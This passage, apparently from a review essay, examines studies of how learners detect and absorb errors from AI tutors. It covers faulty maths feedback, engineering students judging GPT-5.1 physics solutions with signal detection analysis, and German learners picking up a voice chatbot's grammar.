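All four groups in the later trial saw the same questions twice, so repetition alone can't explain why the groups differed. But because the questions were identical, we can't tell from the gains whether learners had learned a method or had only worked out those particular questions.

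The earlier study also shows a weakness of gain scores. Its ChatGPT group went from 43.5% to 60.5%, while the group without hints went from 55.2% to 57.0%. The gains differ by about 15 points, but the final scores differ by only 3.5. The rest of the gap comes from the ChatGPT group's lower starting score. More of its members happened to get college algebra, the hardest topic. Steinbach and colleagues included prior knowledge in their analysis, which should reduce this problem.

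Another possibility is that the faulty feedback still contained a good deal of correct maths, even if every piece of it had an error. Suppose a learner trying to solve 3(x + 2) = 21 is told to divide both sides by 3 to get x + 2 = 7, then add 2 to both sides to get x = 9. The last step should be to subtract 2, which gives x = 5. But the first step is right, and a learner who didn't know how to get rid of the brackets has now seen how to do it.

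This could explain why always-wrong feedback was better than none, but not the half-wrong group's results, since that group's feedback must have contained at least as much correct maths and probably more.

The remaining explanation is chance. The half-wrong group may have learned something even though its gain was not significant, and the abstract reports no significant difference in learning between this group and either of the other two that got feedback. Suppose all three kinds of feedback truly raised scores by half a standard deviation compared with no feedback, and each group had 63 learners. Each comparison with the no-feedback group would then have about an 80% chance of reaching significance at the usual 5% level. In nearly four out of ten such trials, at least one of the three comparisons would not be significant.

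The published pattern would therefore appear if all three kinds of feedback had useful content and one comparison missed the benefit by chance. This explanation is at least as plausible as the idea that learners benefit from a tutor that is always wrong but not from one that is wrong half the time. The gain in the always-wrong group could also be a fluke. Preregistration makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, and the finding needs replication before anyone builds on it.

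### Mistakes with a label

Research on erroneous worked examples gives better support to the idea that people can learn from wrong solutions. A worked example shows a problem with its solution written out, and an erroneous one contains a deliberate mistake. *Using example problems to improve student learning in algebra* (Booth, Lange and colleagues, 2013) reports two classroom experiments with pupils learning to solve equations on a computer tutor. In the first, pupils who explained worked examples during their practice understood the concepts better than pupils who only practised. The second compared types of example, and its results suggest that incorrect examples, alone or together with correct ones, may be especially good for conceptual understanding.

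*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) cites this work and the trial by Steinbach and colleagues as evidence that errors are not harmful in themselves and that their effect depends on how learners engage with them. That is reasonable, but learners in the two studies were in very different situations.

In an erroneous worked example, the pupil knows that a solution is wrong and has to explain why. For example, the solution might go from 2x + 6 = 14 to 2x = 20. She must work out that removing the 6 from the left means subtracting it from both sides, so the next line should be 2x = 8. If she has made the same mistake herself, she now has a reason to stop.

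If a tutor gives her the same line as advice, she has no such task. Without a label marking the line as wrong, she first has to suspect an error, which is the part novices are worst at, and then find the faulty step and replace it with a correct one.

Some learners struggle even with a label. LearnLab's *Corrective self-explanation*, an entry in a learning-science wiki, describes work by Grosse and Renkl in which weaker learners had trouble finding and explaining an error unless the faulty step was highlighted. The entry adds that rejecting a wrong method probably helps only if learners also get the chance to build a correct one. Otherwise they may be stuck, or go back to the wrong method because it is the only one they have.

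Developers can't label an AI tutor's hallucinations, because they would remove any errors they could locate. They can only tell learners that some answers will be wrong. In *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), an experiment with 165 physics students, researchers told students that an AI "peer" could answer up to 40% of questions incorrectly. Students who discussed their misconceptions with it scored 10.5 percentage points higher on a later test than a control group. But the control group had discussed the history of physics, so the result shows that discussing mechanics with a fallible AI teaches more mechanics than discussing another subject. It doesn't show whether the warning or the errors helped.

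### Why occasional errors are harder to catch

If the half-wrong group really did learn less, the likeliest reason is that consistent errors are easier to notice than occasional ones. Part of this is arithmetic. If a learner has a probability d of catching any given error, and each catch is independent, the probability of catching at least one of n errors is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

In the statistics experiment by Li and colleagues, where errors lowered learners' practice scores, d was about 0.15 if reporting an error counts as catching it. At that rate, a learner who received feedback once on each of twelve problems would have an 86% chance of catching at least one error from an always-wrong tutor and a 62% chance with a half-wrong one. With an error rate of 7%, as in the Munich statistics course, the chance would be only 12%. The first two figures are probably too high, because someone who misses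 the first error is more likely to miss the next.

The gap between 86% and 62% isn't huge, and the half-wrong group rated its feedback as less accurate than the always-right group did. What a learner can do after noticing an error probably matters more. A learner with an always-wrong tutor can stop believing it and be right every time. A learner who stops believing a half-wrong tutor loses six good pieces of feedback, while one who keeps trusting it accepts six bad ones. Doing better requires judging each piece separately, which a beginner often can't do.

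Consistency also helps only if learners can see the errors. In algebra, a learner can put x = 9 back into 3(x + 2) = 21, get 33 and know that the answer is wrong. But a tutor that always explains a confidence interval in the same wrong way will seem coherent, and its consistency may make it more convincing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which studies LLM feedback in statistics courses, cites earlier research which found that students are particularly likely to miss an error when the feedback marks their own wrong answer as correct.

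Most real tutors are wrong occasionally. AICET's *Codaveri AI-Assisted Feedback*, from a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports a trial in which GPT-4 Turbo drafted feedback for programming students. Hallucinations appeared in 9% of the feedback, and students could not reliably detect them. Teaching assistants reviewed the drafts first and often added comments, but none deleted any of the AI's text and only one edited it. These assistants knew how to program, so lack of knowledge is not the only reason people let occasional errors through. When most drafts are fine, checking each one carefully can seem like a waste of time.

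The most surprising result of the maths trial has little direct use, because nobody is going to build a tutor that is always wrong. *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics* (2026), which describes an AI teaching assistant, accepts that a tutor's error could help a student who catches it and learns to think critically, but still sensibly aims to minimise false feedback. A follow-up trial would be more useful if it included a group whose feedback was wrong 5 or 10% of the time and tested everyone on new problems a few weeks later.

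## Engineering students judging correct and incorrect AI solutions

A learner whose AI tutor is usually right still has to judge each answer separately. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, tested how well students do this in subjects they have studied. They showed 38 engineering students at one university four solutions written by GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025. Two solutions were right and two were wrong, so the study could measure both how often students accepted wrong solutions and how often they rejected right ones.

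### The four solutions

Students were eligible if they had taken or were taking a course in mechanics, in electricity and magnetism, or in both. Each task consisted of a multiple-choice question, the option GPT-5.1 picked and a brief rationale. Students judged whether the solution was correct and rated their confidence on a three-point scale. Deutsch and Oca told them not to use AI tools.

| Solution | GPT-5.1's answer | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
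|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics 1 | Wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Mechanics 2 | Right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism 1 | Wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Electricity and magnetism 2 | Right | 26 | 12 |

The students rejected wrong solutions in 70 of 76 judgements (92.1%) and right ones in 16 of 76 (21.1%), so they were more accurate on the wrong solutions. Deutsch and Oca report this correctly in their discussion but state the reverse at one point. They also conclude that engineering students do not reliably detect hallucinations, which seems harsh given that the students caught more than nine in ten.

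Twelve of the 16 false rejections came from a single question on electricity and magnetism. Some of those students may have studied only mechanics, or the rationale may have been unconvincing. The survey included only two correct solutions, so it is hard to tell whether these students are generally too suspicious or this one question was difficult.

Students who used AI more frequently tended to get fewer of the four judgements right (Spearman's rank correlation ρ = −0.364, p = .025). Students who were more confident that they could spot hallucinations also tended to do worse, but this correlation was weaker and not statistically significant at the 5% level (ρ = −0.301, p = .066). Most students reported high confidence in their individual judgements, whether right or wrong.

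Deutsch and Oca describe both correlations as links with "hallucination detection accuracy", but the score counts all four judgements, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of correct solutions. Frequent users may have scored lower because they rejected more correct solutions, not because they accepted more incorrect ones. With 38 students, the estimate of the first correlation is also very imprecise (95% confidence interval about −0.6 to −0.05). Even if the link is real, it may arise because students who are weak at physics use AI more.

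### How often GPT-5.1 was wrong

Deutsch and Oca found their wrong solutions by running GPT-5.1 on two standard physics tests, 100 times per question. The model averaged 76.25% on 20 questions from the Force Concept Inventory, which covers basic mechanics, and 57.12% on 26 questions from the Conceptual Survey of Electricity and Magnetism.

These scores probably understate how well the model would do for a student. Deutsch and Oca submitted every question as a screenshot, and chatbots often misread diagrams. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) reports that three chatbots failed on a new physics test mostly because they misinterpreted the images. When they read an image correctly, their physics was almost always right.

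Deutsch and Oca also restricted the model's answer to one letter, so it could not work through the problem in its reply. It may not have done so beforehand either, because the default reasoning level is "none", according to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.1*, and Deutsch and Oca do not state which level they used. OpenAI recommends the highest level when intelligence and reliability matter more than speed.

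GPT-5.1 got 11 of the 20 mechanics questions right every time and three wrong every time. On two of those three, it chose the same wrong option in all 100 attempts, so a student who checked the answer by asking again would have received the same one.

### Sensitivity and bias

Someone who rejected every solution would catch all the errors, even if they couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Signal detection theory separates that ability from the general tendency to reject. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses the theory to analyse how people detect inaccurate AI output.

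Suppose that every solution gives a student some impression of being wrong, which can be weak or strong. Wrong solutions give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, because some right solutions look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The student rejects a solution when the impression passes a threshold. If the impressions from each kind follow a bell curve with the same spread, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

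d′ = z(share of wrong solutions rejected) − z(share of right solutions rejected).

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. For the engineering students,

d′ = z(0.921) − z(0.211) ≈ 1.41 + 0.80 ≈ 2.2.

A d′ of 0 means that a person can't tell right from wrong at all, and 2.2 is good. The position of the threshold is

c = −½ × [z(0.921) + z(0.211)] ≈ −0.3.

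A value of 0 would mean no lean, and a negative value means a lean towards rejection. With the same sensitivity and no lean, the students would have rejected about 87% of the wrong solutions and 13% of the right ones. They rejected a few more of the wrong solutions than that, but also more of the right ones. On the mechanics questions alone, d′ rises to about 2.9 and the lean shrinks to about −0.2, so much of the lean comes from that one difficult question.

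### When errors are rare

Half of the solutions in the survey were wrong, but a good tutor makes far fewer errors. Suppose that a tutor gives 100 answers and four are wrong, and a learner rejects answers at the same rates as the engineering students. She will reject

4 × 0.921 ≈ 3.7 wrong answers and 96 × 0.211 ≈ 20 right ones.

Only about 15% of her rejections are justified, compared with 81% in the survey. She judges answers as well as before, but there are now 24 right answers for every wrong one, so rejecting even a modest share of the right ones produces many unjustified rejections. For half of her rejections to be justified, she could reject no more than about 4% of the right answers.

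Some AI tutors already make fewer errors than this. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, reports five factual errors in the 3,617 messages a model drafted during Eedi's school trial, a rate of 0.14%. The model was given the question and an explanation of the pupil's likely misconception. The researchers looked for errors in the messages that human tutors had changed, so they may have missed some in the messages that tutors approved. At a 0.14% error rate, a learner who judged like the engineering students would reject about 165 right messages for every wrong one.

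The same arithmetic applies to the AI models in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), which looked for misconceptions behind students' correct answers. At the natural rate of 1.6%, the best model would raise about 4.3 false alarms for every genuine case.

So a learner should become harder to alarm as her tutor improves. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, connect this to calibrated trust. In a simplified form, their formula for the best threshold is

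β = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [cost of rejecting a right answer / cost of accepting a wrong one].

The learner should reject an answer only if its appearance is at least β times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. If accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, β is 1 when half the answers are wrong and 24 when 4% are. With the engineering students' sensitivity and a threshold of 24, a learner would catch only 15 of the 40 errors in 1,000 answers but reject about five right answers, making about 30 mistakes in total. She would make 40 if she accepted everything and about 205 if she kept the students' threshold.

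If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally bad, then even a learner who is good at judging answers can therefore do barely better than one who believes them all. But accepting a wrong answer is often worse. A false belief about how forces work can undermine a student's work for a whole course, while doubting a right answer may only mean a few extra minutes with a textbook. The students' threshold would be the best one with this tutor if accepting a wrong answer were about 47 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

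A learner who looks up every answer she rejects makes about 24 checks per 100 answers and finds 3.7 errors, or one for every six or seven checks. Choosing answers to check at random would take 25 checks per error, so her suspicions are a useful guide to what to check, even though most of them are wrong. But if she disbelieves the answers she rejects without looking them up, she loses 20 correct answers per 100 to avoid fewer than four false ones.

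She can do better by using different thresholds for different kinds of question. A tutor that is wrong 4% of the time overall might be wrong 30% of the time on questions with diagrams, which would lower β from 24 to about 2.3 for those questions. Like the beginner in astronomy, she needs to know which kinds of question her tutor gets wrong. The differences can be large. GPT-5.1 was perfect on some physics questions and did very badly on others.

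In practice, people's thresholds shift as errors become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses experiments in which undergraduates sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. As cancerous cells became rarer, participants raised fewer false alarms but missed a larger share of the cancerous cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, participants missed 51.1% of them. Learners with a good tutor would probably change in the same way, rejecting fewer correct solutions but missing a larger share of the errors. The figures of 20 mistaken rejections and 3.7 justified ones are therefore both likely to be too high.

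### Knowledge and the feeling of knowledge

The engineering students knew some physics, but the survey had no comparison group without that knowledge. A study with a classroom robot shows more clearly how knowledge affects these judgments. In *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues had 77 pupils in Years 3 to 5 of an English primary school answer maths questions in writing. A robot then gave an answer generated by GPT-3.5, and the pupils rated how correct it was by choosing one of five faces. Half of the answers in each session contained an error. When the robot was wrong, it apologised and read out the correct answer.

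The pupils rejected 72% of the robot's wrong answers and 17% of its right ones, excluding partly right answers. Helal and colleagues stress that pupils who had solved a problem themselves were better at catching the robot's errors on it, rejecting 81% of the wrong answers. But solving the problem made a much larger difference when the robot was right. Pupils who had solved it rejected only 4% of the right answers, compared with 44% among pupils who had not. A child who has written down 36 will often conclude that the robot is wrong when it gives the correct answer of 42. The children could hear one another and the teachers, so the figures may not hold for a child working alone.

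Professional experience does not guarantee knowledge of a specific task. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, meaning specific, sincere and directed at effort. Everyone first completed a short training module. Without AI, the tutors got 69.6% right and the others 71.4%, not a significant difference. Participants then judged more examples with advice from GPT-4 that the researchers had arranged to be right 80% of the time.

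The tutors rejected more of the wrong advice than the non-tutors did, but also more of the right advice. The last column of this table gives d′ as calculated from the published counts and averages:

| Who was judging | Wrong answers or advice rejected | Right answers or advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering students | 92% | 21% | 2.2 |
| Primary pupils who had solved the problem | 81% | 4% | 2.6 |
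| Primary pupils who had not solved it | 64% | 44% | 0.5 |
| Trained tutors | 30% | 18% | 0.4 |
| Non-tutors | 20% | 11% | 0.4 |

The tasks differ too much across studies to rank all the groups, but groups within a study can be compared. The tutors and non-tutors were equally poor at telling good advice from bad, but the tutors were more willing to overrule it. This lowered their accuracy, because most of the advice was right. With the AI's help, the tutors averaged about 72% and the non-tutors about 76%. Anyone who accepted all of the advice would have scored 80%.

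Participants also found it hard to catch the AI's mistakes because these tended to be on difficult examples. Without AI, both groups got more than half of those examples wrong, compared with about a quarter of the others. A tutor is more dangerous than one would expect from its overall error rate if it fails on the questions a learner also finds hard.

When the AI gave written reasons for its advice, participants accepted more of it, whether it was right or wrong, and their accuracy did not improve significantly. This is worrying because AI tutors give reasons for almost everything.

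People who already have an opinion often stick to it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, fake videos and news headlines. When people's own judgement conflicted with the AI's, they rejected wrong advice 80% of the time but adopted right advice only 34% of the time. The AI was right in most of these conflicts, so people would have done better by taking its advice more often. Berger and colleagues found that people were too reluctant to take advice and poor at telling which advice to take. A beginner who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject differs from these people because she has no opinion to defend.

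*The Illusion of Understanding* (Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues, 2025) suggests that prior knowledge can even make pupils worse at judging AI replies. In the study, 63 French pupils aged 14 to 15 investigated six science problems with ChatGPT and rated every reply. The researchers classed replies as high-level if they explained a mechanism or otherwise helped with the task, and low-level if they were vague, isolated or circular. Pupils accepted 75.9% of the high-level replies and 71.4% of the low-level ones. Their average d′, a measure of how well they distinguished the two, was 0.07, which is no better than chance. Pupils who reported more prior knowledge were worse at telling the two apart (β = −.35, p = .042).

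These pupils were rating usefulness, not truth, and a vague reply can be entirely accurate. The scoring also makes their performance look worse than it was. Abdelghani and colleagues counted the middle of the three ratings as acceptance, although it meant that a reply was general or incomplete and did not fully help. A pupil who correctly recognised a reply as vague could therefore count as having accepted it. Only 14 of the 63 pupils ever sent a follow-up question, which is better evidence of a problem.

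The measure of knowledge was also the pupils' own confidence that they knew the topic. This fits the engineering survey, where students who trusted their ability to spot hallucinations did no better and possibly worse. The robot study measured whether pupils could solve the problem, and found that knowledge helped a great deal. Feeling knowledgeable does not protect a learner in this way, and may make her less inclined to check.

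### Judging an answer and noticing an error

The engineering students caught 92% of errors, while learners using the statistics chatbot reported only about 15% of the planted ones. The engineering students had studied the subject and the statistics learners were still practising it, which must explain part of the gap. The tasks were also very different. Deutsch and Oca asked students only to decide whether each solution was correct. Someone who is studying is trying to understand the topic or finish the homework, and has to think of asking whether the explanation is true.

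Research on the "Moses illusion" shows that the task people are given can affect how often they miss an error, even when they know the relevant fact. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know that Noah built the Ark. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) recounts the original experiments by Erickson and Mattson, in which people who had the knowledge missed such errors 52.3% of the time when answering questions and 26.5% of the time when judging whether statements were true or false. The true-or-false statements also moved the wrong name to the start of the sentence, so the judging task may not explain the whole difference.

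Speckmann and Unkelbach then warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable and offered "can't say" as an option every time. In their first experiment, participants still answered almost half of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong with them. In later experiments, paying people for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly, so carelessness is not the main cause. People who are busy answering a question seem to check its wording only roughly against what they remember, and Moses is similar enough to Noah that they miss the substitution.

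An AI tutor's errors often consist of one wrong term or step in an otherwise familiar explanation. A student who knows that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate in a vacuum may miss a sentence that implies otherwise while looking for the formula she needs. The engineering survey therefore gives close to an upper limit on what these students would catch while studying.

A learner can make studying more like judging by writing down her own answer before she reads the tutor's, as the primary pupils did. If the two answers differ, she knows that at least one is wrong and where to start checking, but she still has to work out which. The pupils who had got the problem wrong themselves judged 44% of the robot's correct answers to be wrong.

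## German learners who reused a voice chatbot's grammar

The engineering students had to decide whether an answer was true. Someone who practises a foreign language with a chatbot can also absorb the language it uses without judging it. People tend to reuse the words and sentence patterns they have just heard. This helps a learner practise correct forms without having to study them, but she may also practise any mistakes or odd phrases the chatbot uses.

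### Alignment and priming

In *Toward a mechanistic psychology of dialogue*, Pickering and Garrod (2004) call this process alignment. Two speakers are aligned at some level, such as vocabulary or grammar, when they have the same mental representation at that level. Pickering and Garrod think alignment comes mostly from priming, in which hearing an utterance activates a representation and makes the hearer more likely to use it when she speaks. On their account, this is largely automatic and takes almost no effort.

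Pickering and Garrod describe an experiment by Holly Branigan and colleagues in which two people took turns describing pictures. One of them was secretly working for the researchers and followed a script, in which a cowboy was either "offering the banana to the robber" or "offering the robber the banana". The other person's next description tended to have the same structure. The effect was considerably stronger when both descriptions used the same verb. Pickering and Garrod explain this by proposing that the mind links each verb to the constructions it can appear in. Hearing "giving the book to the clown" activates the verb and the construction together and strengthens the link between them, so the construction comes to mind more easily the next time the speaker needs that verb.

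Krauss and Pardo (2004), in *Is Alignment Always the Result of Automatic Priming?*, argue that automatic priming fails to explain much of what happens in dialogue, and they want to add processes that are less automatic but not fully deliberate. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) contrasts priming with a conscious route, in which speakers cooperate to establish common ground. A learner on this conscious route who hears the word she was missing can decide whether to use it, but when she repeats a phrase through priming, she has no such moment to ask whether it is right.

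Machines can prime people too. *Investigating syntactic priming cumulative effects in MT-human interaction* reviews experiments in which a talking computer influenced whether people said "give the waitress an apple" or "give the apple to the waitress". In *Stronger Syntactic Alignment in the Presence of an Interlocutor*, Schoot, Hagoort and Segaert (2019) found that priming of passive sentences was stronger when people had a conversation partner than when they heard a recording. A voice chatbot answers like a partner but is not in the room, so it was hard to predict how strongly it would prime a learner.

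### A haunted house in German

For *What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026), Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues recorded 78 students in their second or third year of university German, at two universities in Belgium and two in the United States. Each student did one spot-the-difference task with a classmate and another with gpt-realtime, an OpenAI model that listens and replies in speech.

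An artist drew eight rooms of a haunted house in two versions, which differed in details such as the position of a ghost or a missing object. Each student discussed four rooms with a classmate and four with the AI. The partners had one version each and had to find the differences by talking in German. Before each conversation, the student described her own version of the rooms alone. Forty-six students talked to the classmate first and 32 to the AI first.

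In pilot tests the model hallucinated too much when it had to interpret the pictures, so the researchers gave it written English descriptions that they had checked. They also told it to speak informally and keep its turns to one or two sentences. Learners still spoke for less of the time with the AI (37%) than with a classmate (48%). The AI conversations were also shorter, so these averages imply that learners spoke for just under four minutes with the AI and about six with a classmate.

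Learners took an average of about 22 turns in a conversation with the AI and 66 in one with a classmate. Their turns with the AI were longer, at 18 words instead of 12, and had fewer pauses. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 400 words spoken to the AI and 800 to the classmate, so learners got about twice as much speaking practice with the classmate.

### How the researchers counted uptake

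Uptake is a learner's reuse of a word or construction that the other speaker used first. To measure it, the researchers needed a way to exclude what learners would have said anyway.

For vocabulary, the researchers used the student's first solo description as a baseline. Suppose the AI mentions a *Kronleuchter* (chandelier) and the learner later uses the word. It counts as adopted if she had not used it before the AI did, in the baseline or anywhere else. Each word counts only once, however often she repeats it. If her classmate had already supplied the word in an earlier conversation, it counts as coming from the classmate. The researchers also excluded about 700 very common words on a beginners' list, since a second-year student already knows most of them.

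For grammar, they looked for four patterns: an article that matches its noun, a preposition followed by a particular case, an adjective with the right ending, and a contraction such as *im* for *in dem*. In *mit dem Hund* ("with the dog"), for example, *mit* requires the dative case, which changes the dictionary form *der Hund* to *dem Hund*. English has nothing like this, and English speakers often get it wrong. The software records uptake if the learner uses *mit dem Hund* only after the AI has used it in that conversation.

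Grammatical priming tends to fade quickly, so the researchers also checked whether the partner had used the pattern recently. They defined "recently" in three ways:

- in the partner's last three turns
- in the last 15 seconds of the partner's speech
- among the partner's last 15 grammatical patterns

The first definition unfairly favors a talkative AI, because three of its turns contain much more German than three of a classmate's. The last definition removes this advantage by giving learners the same amount of grammar to copy from each partner.

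The grammar measure has two weaknesses that the vocabulary measure lacks or has to a lesser degree. It treats each conversation separately and leaves out the solo descriptions, so a student who had already said *mit dem Hund* correctly on her own could get credit for picking it up from the AI ten minutes later. Each pattern also includes its noun, so a learner who hears *mit dem Hund* and then says *mit dem Geist* ("with the ghost") gets no credit, though this would be better evidence that she had picked up the dative than repeating the phrase. The measure therefore mostly captures the reuse of particular phrases.

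### New words

The AI used an average of 79.6 words that were not in the learner's baseline, and classmates used 36.4. Learners adopted 9.3% of the AI's new words and 16.2% of their classmates'.

Learners adopted slightly more words from the AI than from classmates, about 7.3 against 6.1, even though these were a much smaller percentage of the words it offered. A student describing a room needs only so many nouns, so the percentage she adopts falls if her partner offers twice as many.

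The researchers therefore fitted a regression that controlled for how many new words were on offer and how much the learner said. Learners adopted about one more word for every ten extra words on offer, and about one more for every 200 extra words they said themselves. The AI offered more new words than classmates did, but learners spoke less with it. With both factors held constant, learners adopted an estimated 1.8 fewer words from the AI than from a classmate, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .062). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.6 fewer to 0.1 more, so the data are just about compatible with equal uptake but fit an advantage for classmates better.

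The order of the conversations also matters, since both were about the same haunted house and the first partner had first claim on its vocabulary. Comparing students at the same point in the session gives the AI the higher count both times:

| Conversation | Words adopted from the AI | Words adopted from a classmate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11.2 | 8.6 | .079 |
| Second | 4.6 | 2.6 | .003 |

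These comparisons do not correct for the AI's larger supply of words. So a student who wants to use more new words in ten minutes of practice may do a little better with the AI, but there is no sign that she picks up its words more easily.

### Recent grammar

The AI's advantage was clearer on grammar. The table's last column shows that advantage after adjusting for how many different patterns the partner and the learner each used.

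| Where the partner had used the pattern | Reused from the AI | Reused from a classmate | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last three turns | 6.3 | 2.9 | 3.18 |
| Last 15 seconds of speech | 5.7 | 2.7 | 3.04 |
| Last 15 patterns | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.84 |
| Anywhere earlier in the conversation | 7.3 | 5.4 | 1.55 |

The first three differences are statistically significant, but the last is not (p = .090). The evidence that learners reused the AI's patterns sooner is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reused more of them overall.

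Scheinberg and colleagues suggest that the AI's complete, regular sentences are easier to copy than a classmate's fragments and restarts. This is plausible, since a classmate who says "with the... mit... the dog, Hund" hasn't given anyone a phrase to reuse.

Learners' own grammar was about as accurate with the AI (.82) as with a classmate (.80). The accuracy check left out case after prepositions such as *auf* ("on") and *in*, which take the dative for a location and the accusative for a movement, because the software could not tell which was meant. People use these prepositions constantly when describing where things are in a room, so the figures miss a kind of mistake that was probably common.

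The researchers also counted corrections, in which a learner got a form wrong, heard the partner use the right one, and later produced it correctly. These were rare in the ten-minute AI conversations, with 27 across 78 conversations, or about one for every three. There were 38 with classmates, but the difference was not significant.

Students' satisfaction would have been a poor guide to how much of the AI's language they had reused. Among the 55 who completed surveys before and after, those who had spoken to the AI with fewer pauses were more satisfied, but reusing more of its vocabulary or grammar made no detectable difference.

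### Influence or the same picture

Two people describing nearly identical pictures will say many of the same things even if neither influences the other. Suppose both pictures show a dog on a carpet. The AI mentions the dog first because it talks more, and the learner replies that her picture has a dog too. The software records this as uptake, but she might have used the same words if the AI had said nothing.

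For vocabulary, the baseline accounts for much of this, because a learner who sees a dog will usually mention it when she describes the picture alone. The grammar measure has no comparable control. The recency windows don't help much either, since a person answering a remark about a dog is likely to mention the dog within seconds. Adjusting for the number of patterns accounts for how much the AI says, but not for how closely the learner's replies follow its topics.

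Scheinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate priming from the effects of the shared task, although elsewhere they say that the windowed results confirm "genuine structural priming". The acknowledgement fits the data better. An easy check would be to compare each learner's speech with another AI conversation about the same rooms, one she never heard. Any apparent "uptake" from that conversation must come from the picture.

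A better test would randomly assign half the learners to an AI that says *der Mann mit dem Hund* ("the man with the dog") and the other half to one that says *der Mann, der einen Hund hat* ("the man who has a dog"). Both are good German and describe the same picture, so a difference in what the learners say afterwards would have to come from the AI. Branigan and colleagues did essentially this with the cowboy and the banana.

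The partners also differed in other ways. The AI worked from text and had only a voice, while classmates saw the pictures and met face to face or on Zoom. Half of the students had Dutch as their only first language. Dutch is closely related to German, and learners whose first language is less similar to German might reuse more or less of a partner's grammar. The result also comes from only one model with one set of instructions.

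### Whether it lasts

Scheinberg and colleagues did not retest the students later, and they are careful to call a reused word "adopted" rather than "learned". A student can repeat *mit dem Hund* immediately and go back to *mit der Hund* the next morning.

An experiment with human-written sentences gives some idea of what learners might retain. English speakers can say either "A cowboy gives a cup to a pirate" or "A cowboy gives a pirate a cup", but Spanish has an equivalent only for the first. In *Short- and long-term L2 syntactic learning through verb-repetition priming*, Morales, Guerra and Branigan had 71 Spanish-speaking learners of English describe pictures immediately after sentences of both types. Another 70 described the same pictures after sentences such as "There is a cowboy, a cup, and a pirate", which named the people and the object but used neither structure.

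All the learners also described pictures without a preceding example before the exercise, right after it and a week later. Right after the exercise, use of the construction that Spanish lacks had risen much more in the first group than in the second. A week later the difference was only marginally significant (p = .059). The estimated effect was still about four-fifths of its initial size but much less precise, so learners may have kept most of their gain or rather little of it.

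The exercise also concentrated on one construction. In ordinary conversation, a learner hears dozens of patterns a few times each and would probably retain less of any one of them. But someone who talks to the same chatbot every evening for a year hears its most common constructions thousands of times.

### Wrong forms

If priming helps a learner produce *mit dem Hund*, it should also help her produce the incorrect *mit den Hund*. Hearing a phrase makes it easier to produce whether or not it is correct, and only what the learner already knows can stop her from repeating an error. This is an inference from how priming works, because Scheinberg and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's German and did not report how often learners repeated their partner's mistakes.

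Even people who know the correct form sometimes repeat a wrong one. In Tanaka's *Lexically Mediated Ungrammatical Structural Priming in Japanese*, 33 participants read sentences and then described pictures aloud. Some of the sentences had the wrong case particle, roughly like the English "The artist pushed to the police car". Participants used the wrong particle in 8.8% of their descriptions after reading these sentences, and in none after reading correct sentences of the same type.

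The effect was much weaker, and no longer clear, when the picture called for a different verb. *How do people produce ungrammatical utterances?* (Ivanova, Pickering and colleagues, 2012) found the same limit in four experiments with sentences such as "The dancer donates the soldier the apple". People produced this kind of error only after they had met the same verb in the same wrong construction. So learners would probably pick up a chatbot's mistake as a particular faulty phrase, at least at first, and not as a general change to their grammar. But the learners in the German study did mostly reuse particular phrases.

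Tanaka's participants knew a correct alternative and used it more than 90% of the time, but a beginner may not know one. *Reduced Competition Effects and Noisier Representations in a Second Language* (Tachihara and Goldberg, 2019) reports five studies of how people react to unusual phrasing. Native speakers strongly dislike a new way of saying something when a conventional one exists, presumably because the conventional one comes to mind and competes with it. Second-language speakers felt less of this competition and accepted the new phrasing more readily. A learner who has never heard *mit dem Hund* has no correct form to compete with *mit den Hund*, so she should pick up the wrong form about as easily as the right one.

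How often learners would pick up wrong grammar depends on how many mistakes their partner makes. Counting the whole conversation, learners reused 7.3 of the AI's 155 different patterns, or about one in 21. If 2% of the 155 were wrong and learners reused those as often as the rest, a learner would pick up one wrong pattern in roughly every seven conversations. Students talking to each other had an accuracy of .80, so about 18 of a classmate's 90 patterns would be wrong, and the learner would pick up about one per conversation. By this rough estimate, the AI is the safer partner for a learner worried about copying bad grammar.

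The AI's errors could still be more persistent. Classmates make different mistakes, but a model that gets a phrase wrong may well repeat the mistake every evening, and the learner has less reason to doubt it. The model may also repeat the learner's own mistakes. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* reports that LLMs shift towards the sentence structures of whoever they are talking to. If they also adopt a learner's faulty constructions, which would need testing, she could hear her own error from a fluent speaker and conclude that it is correct.

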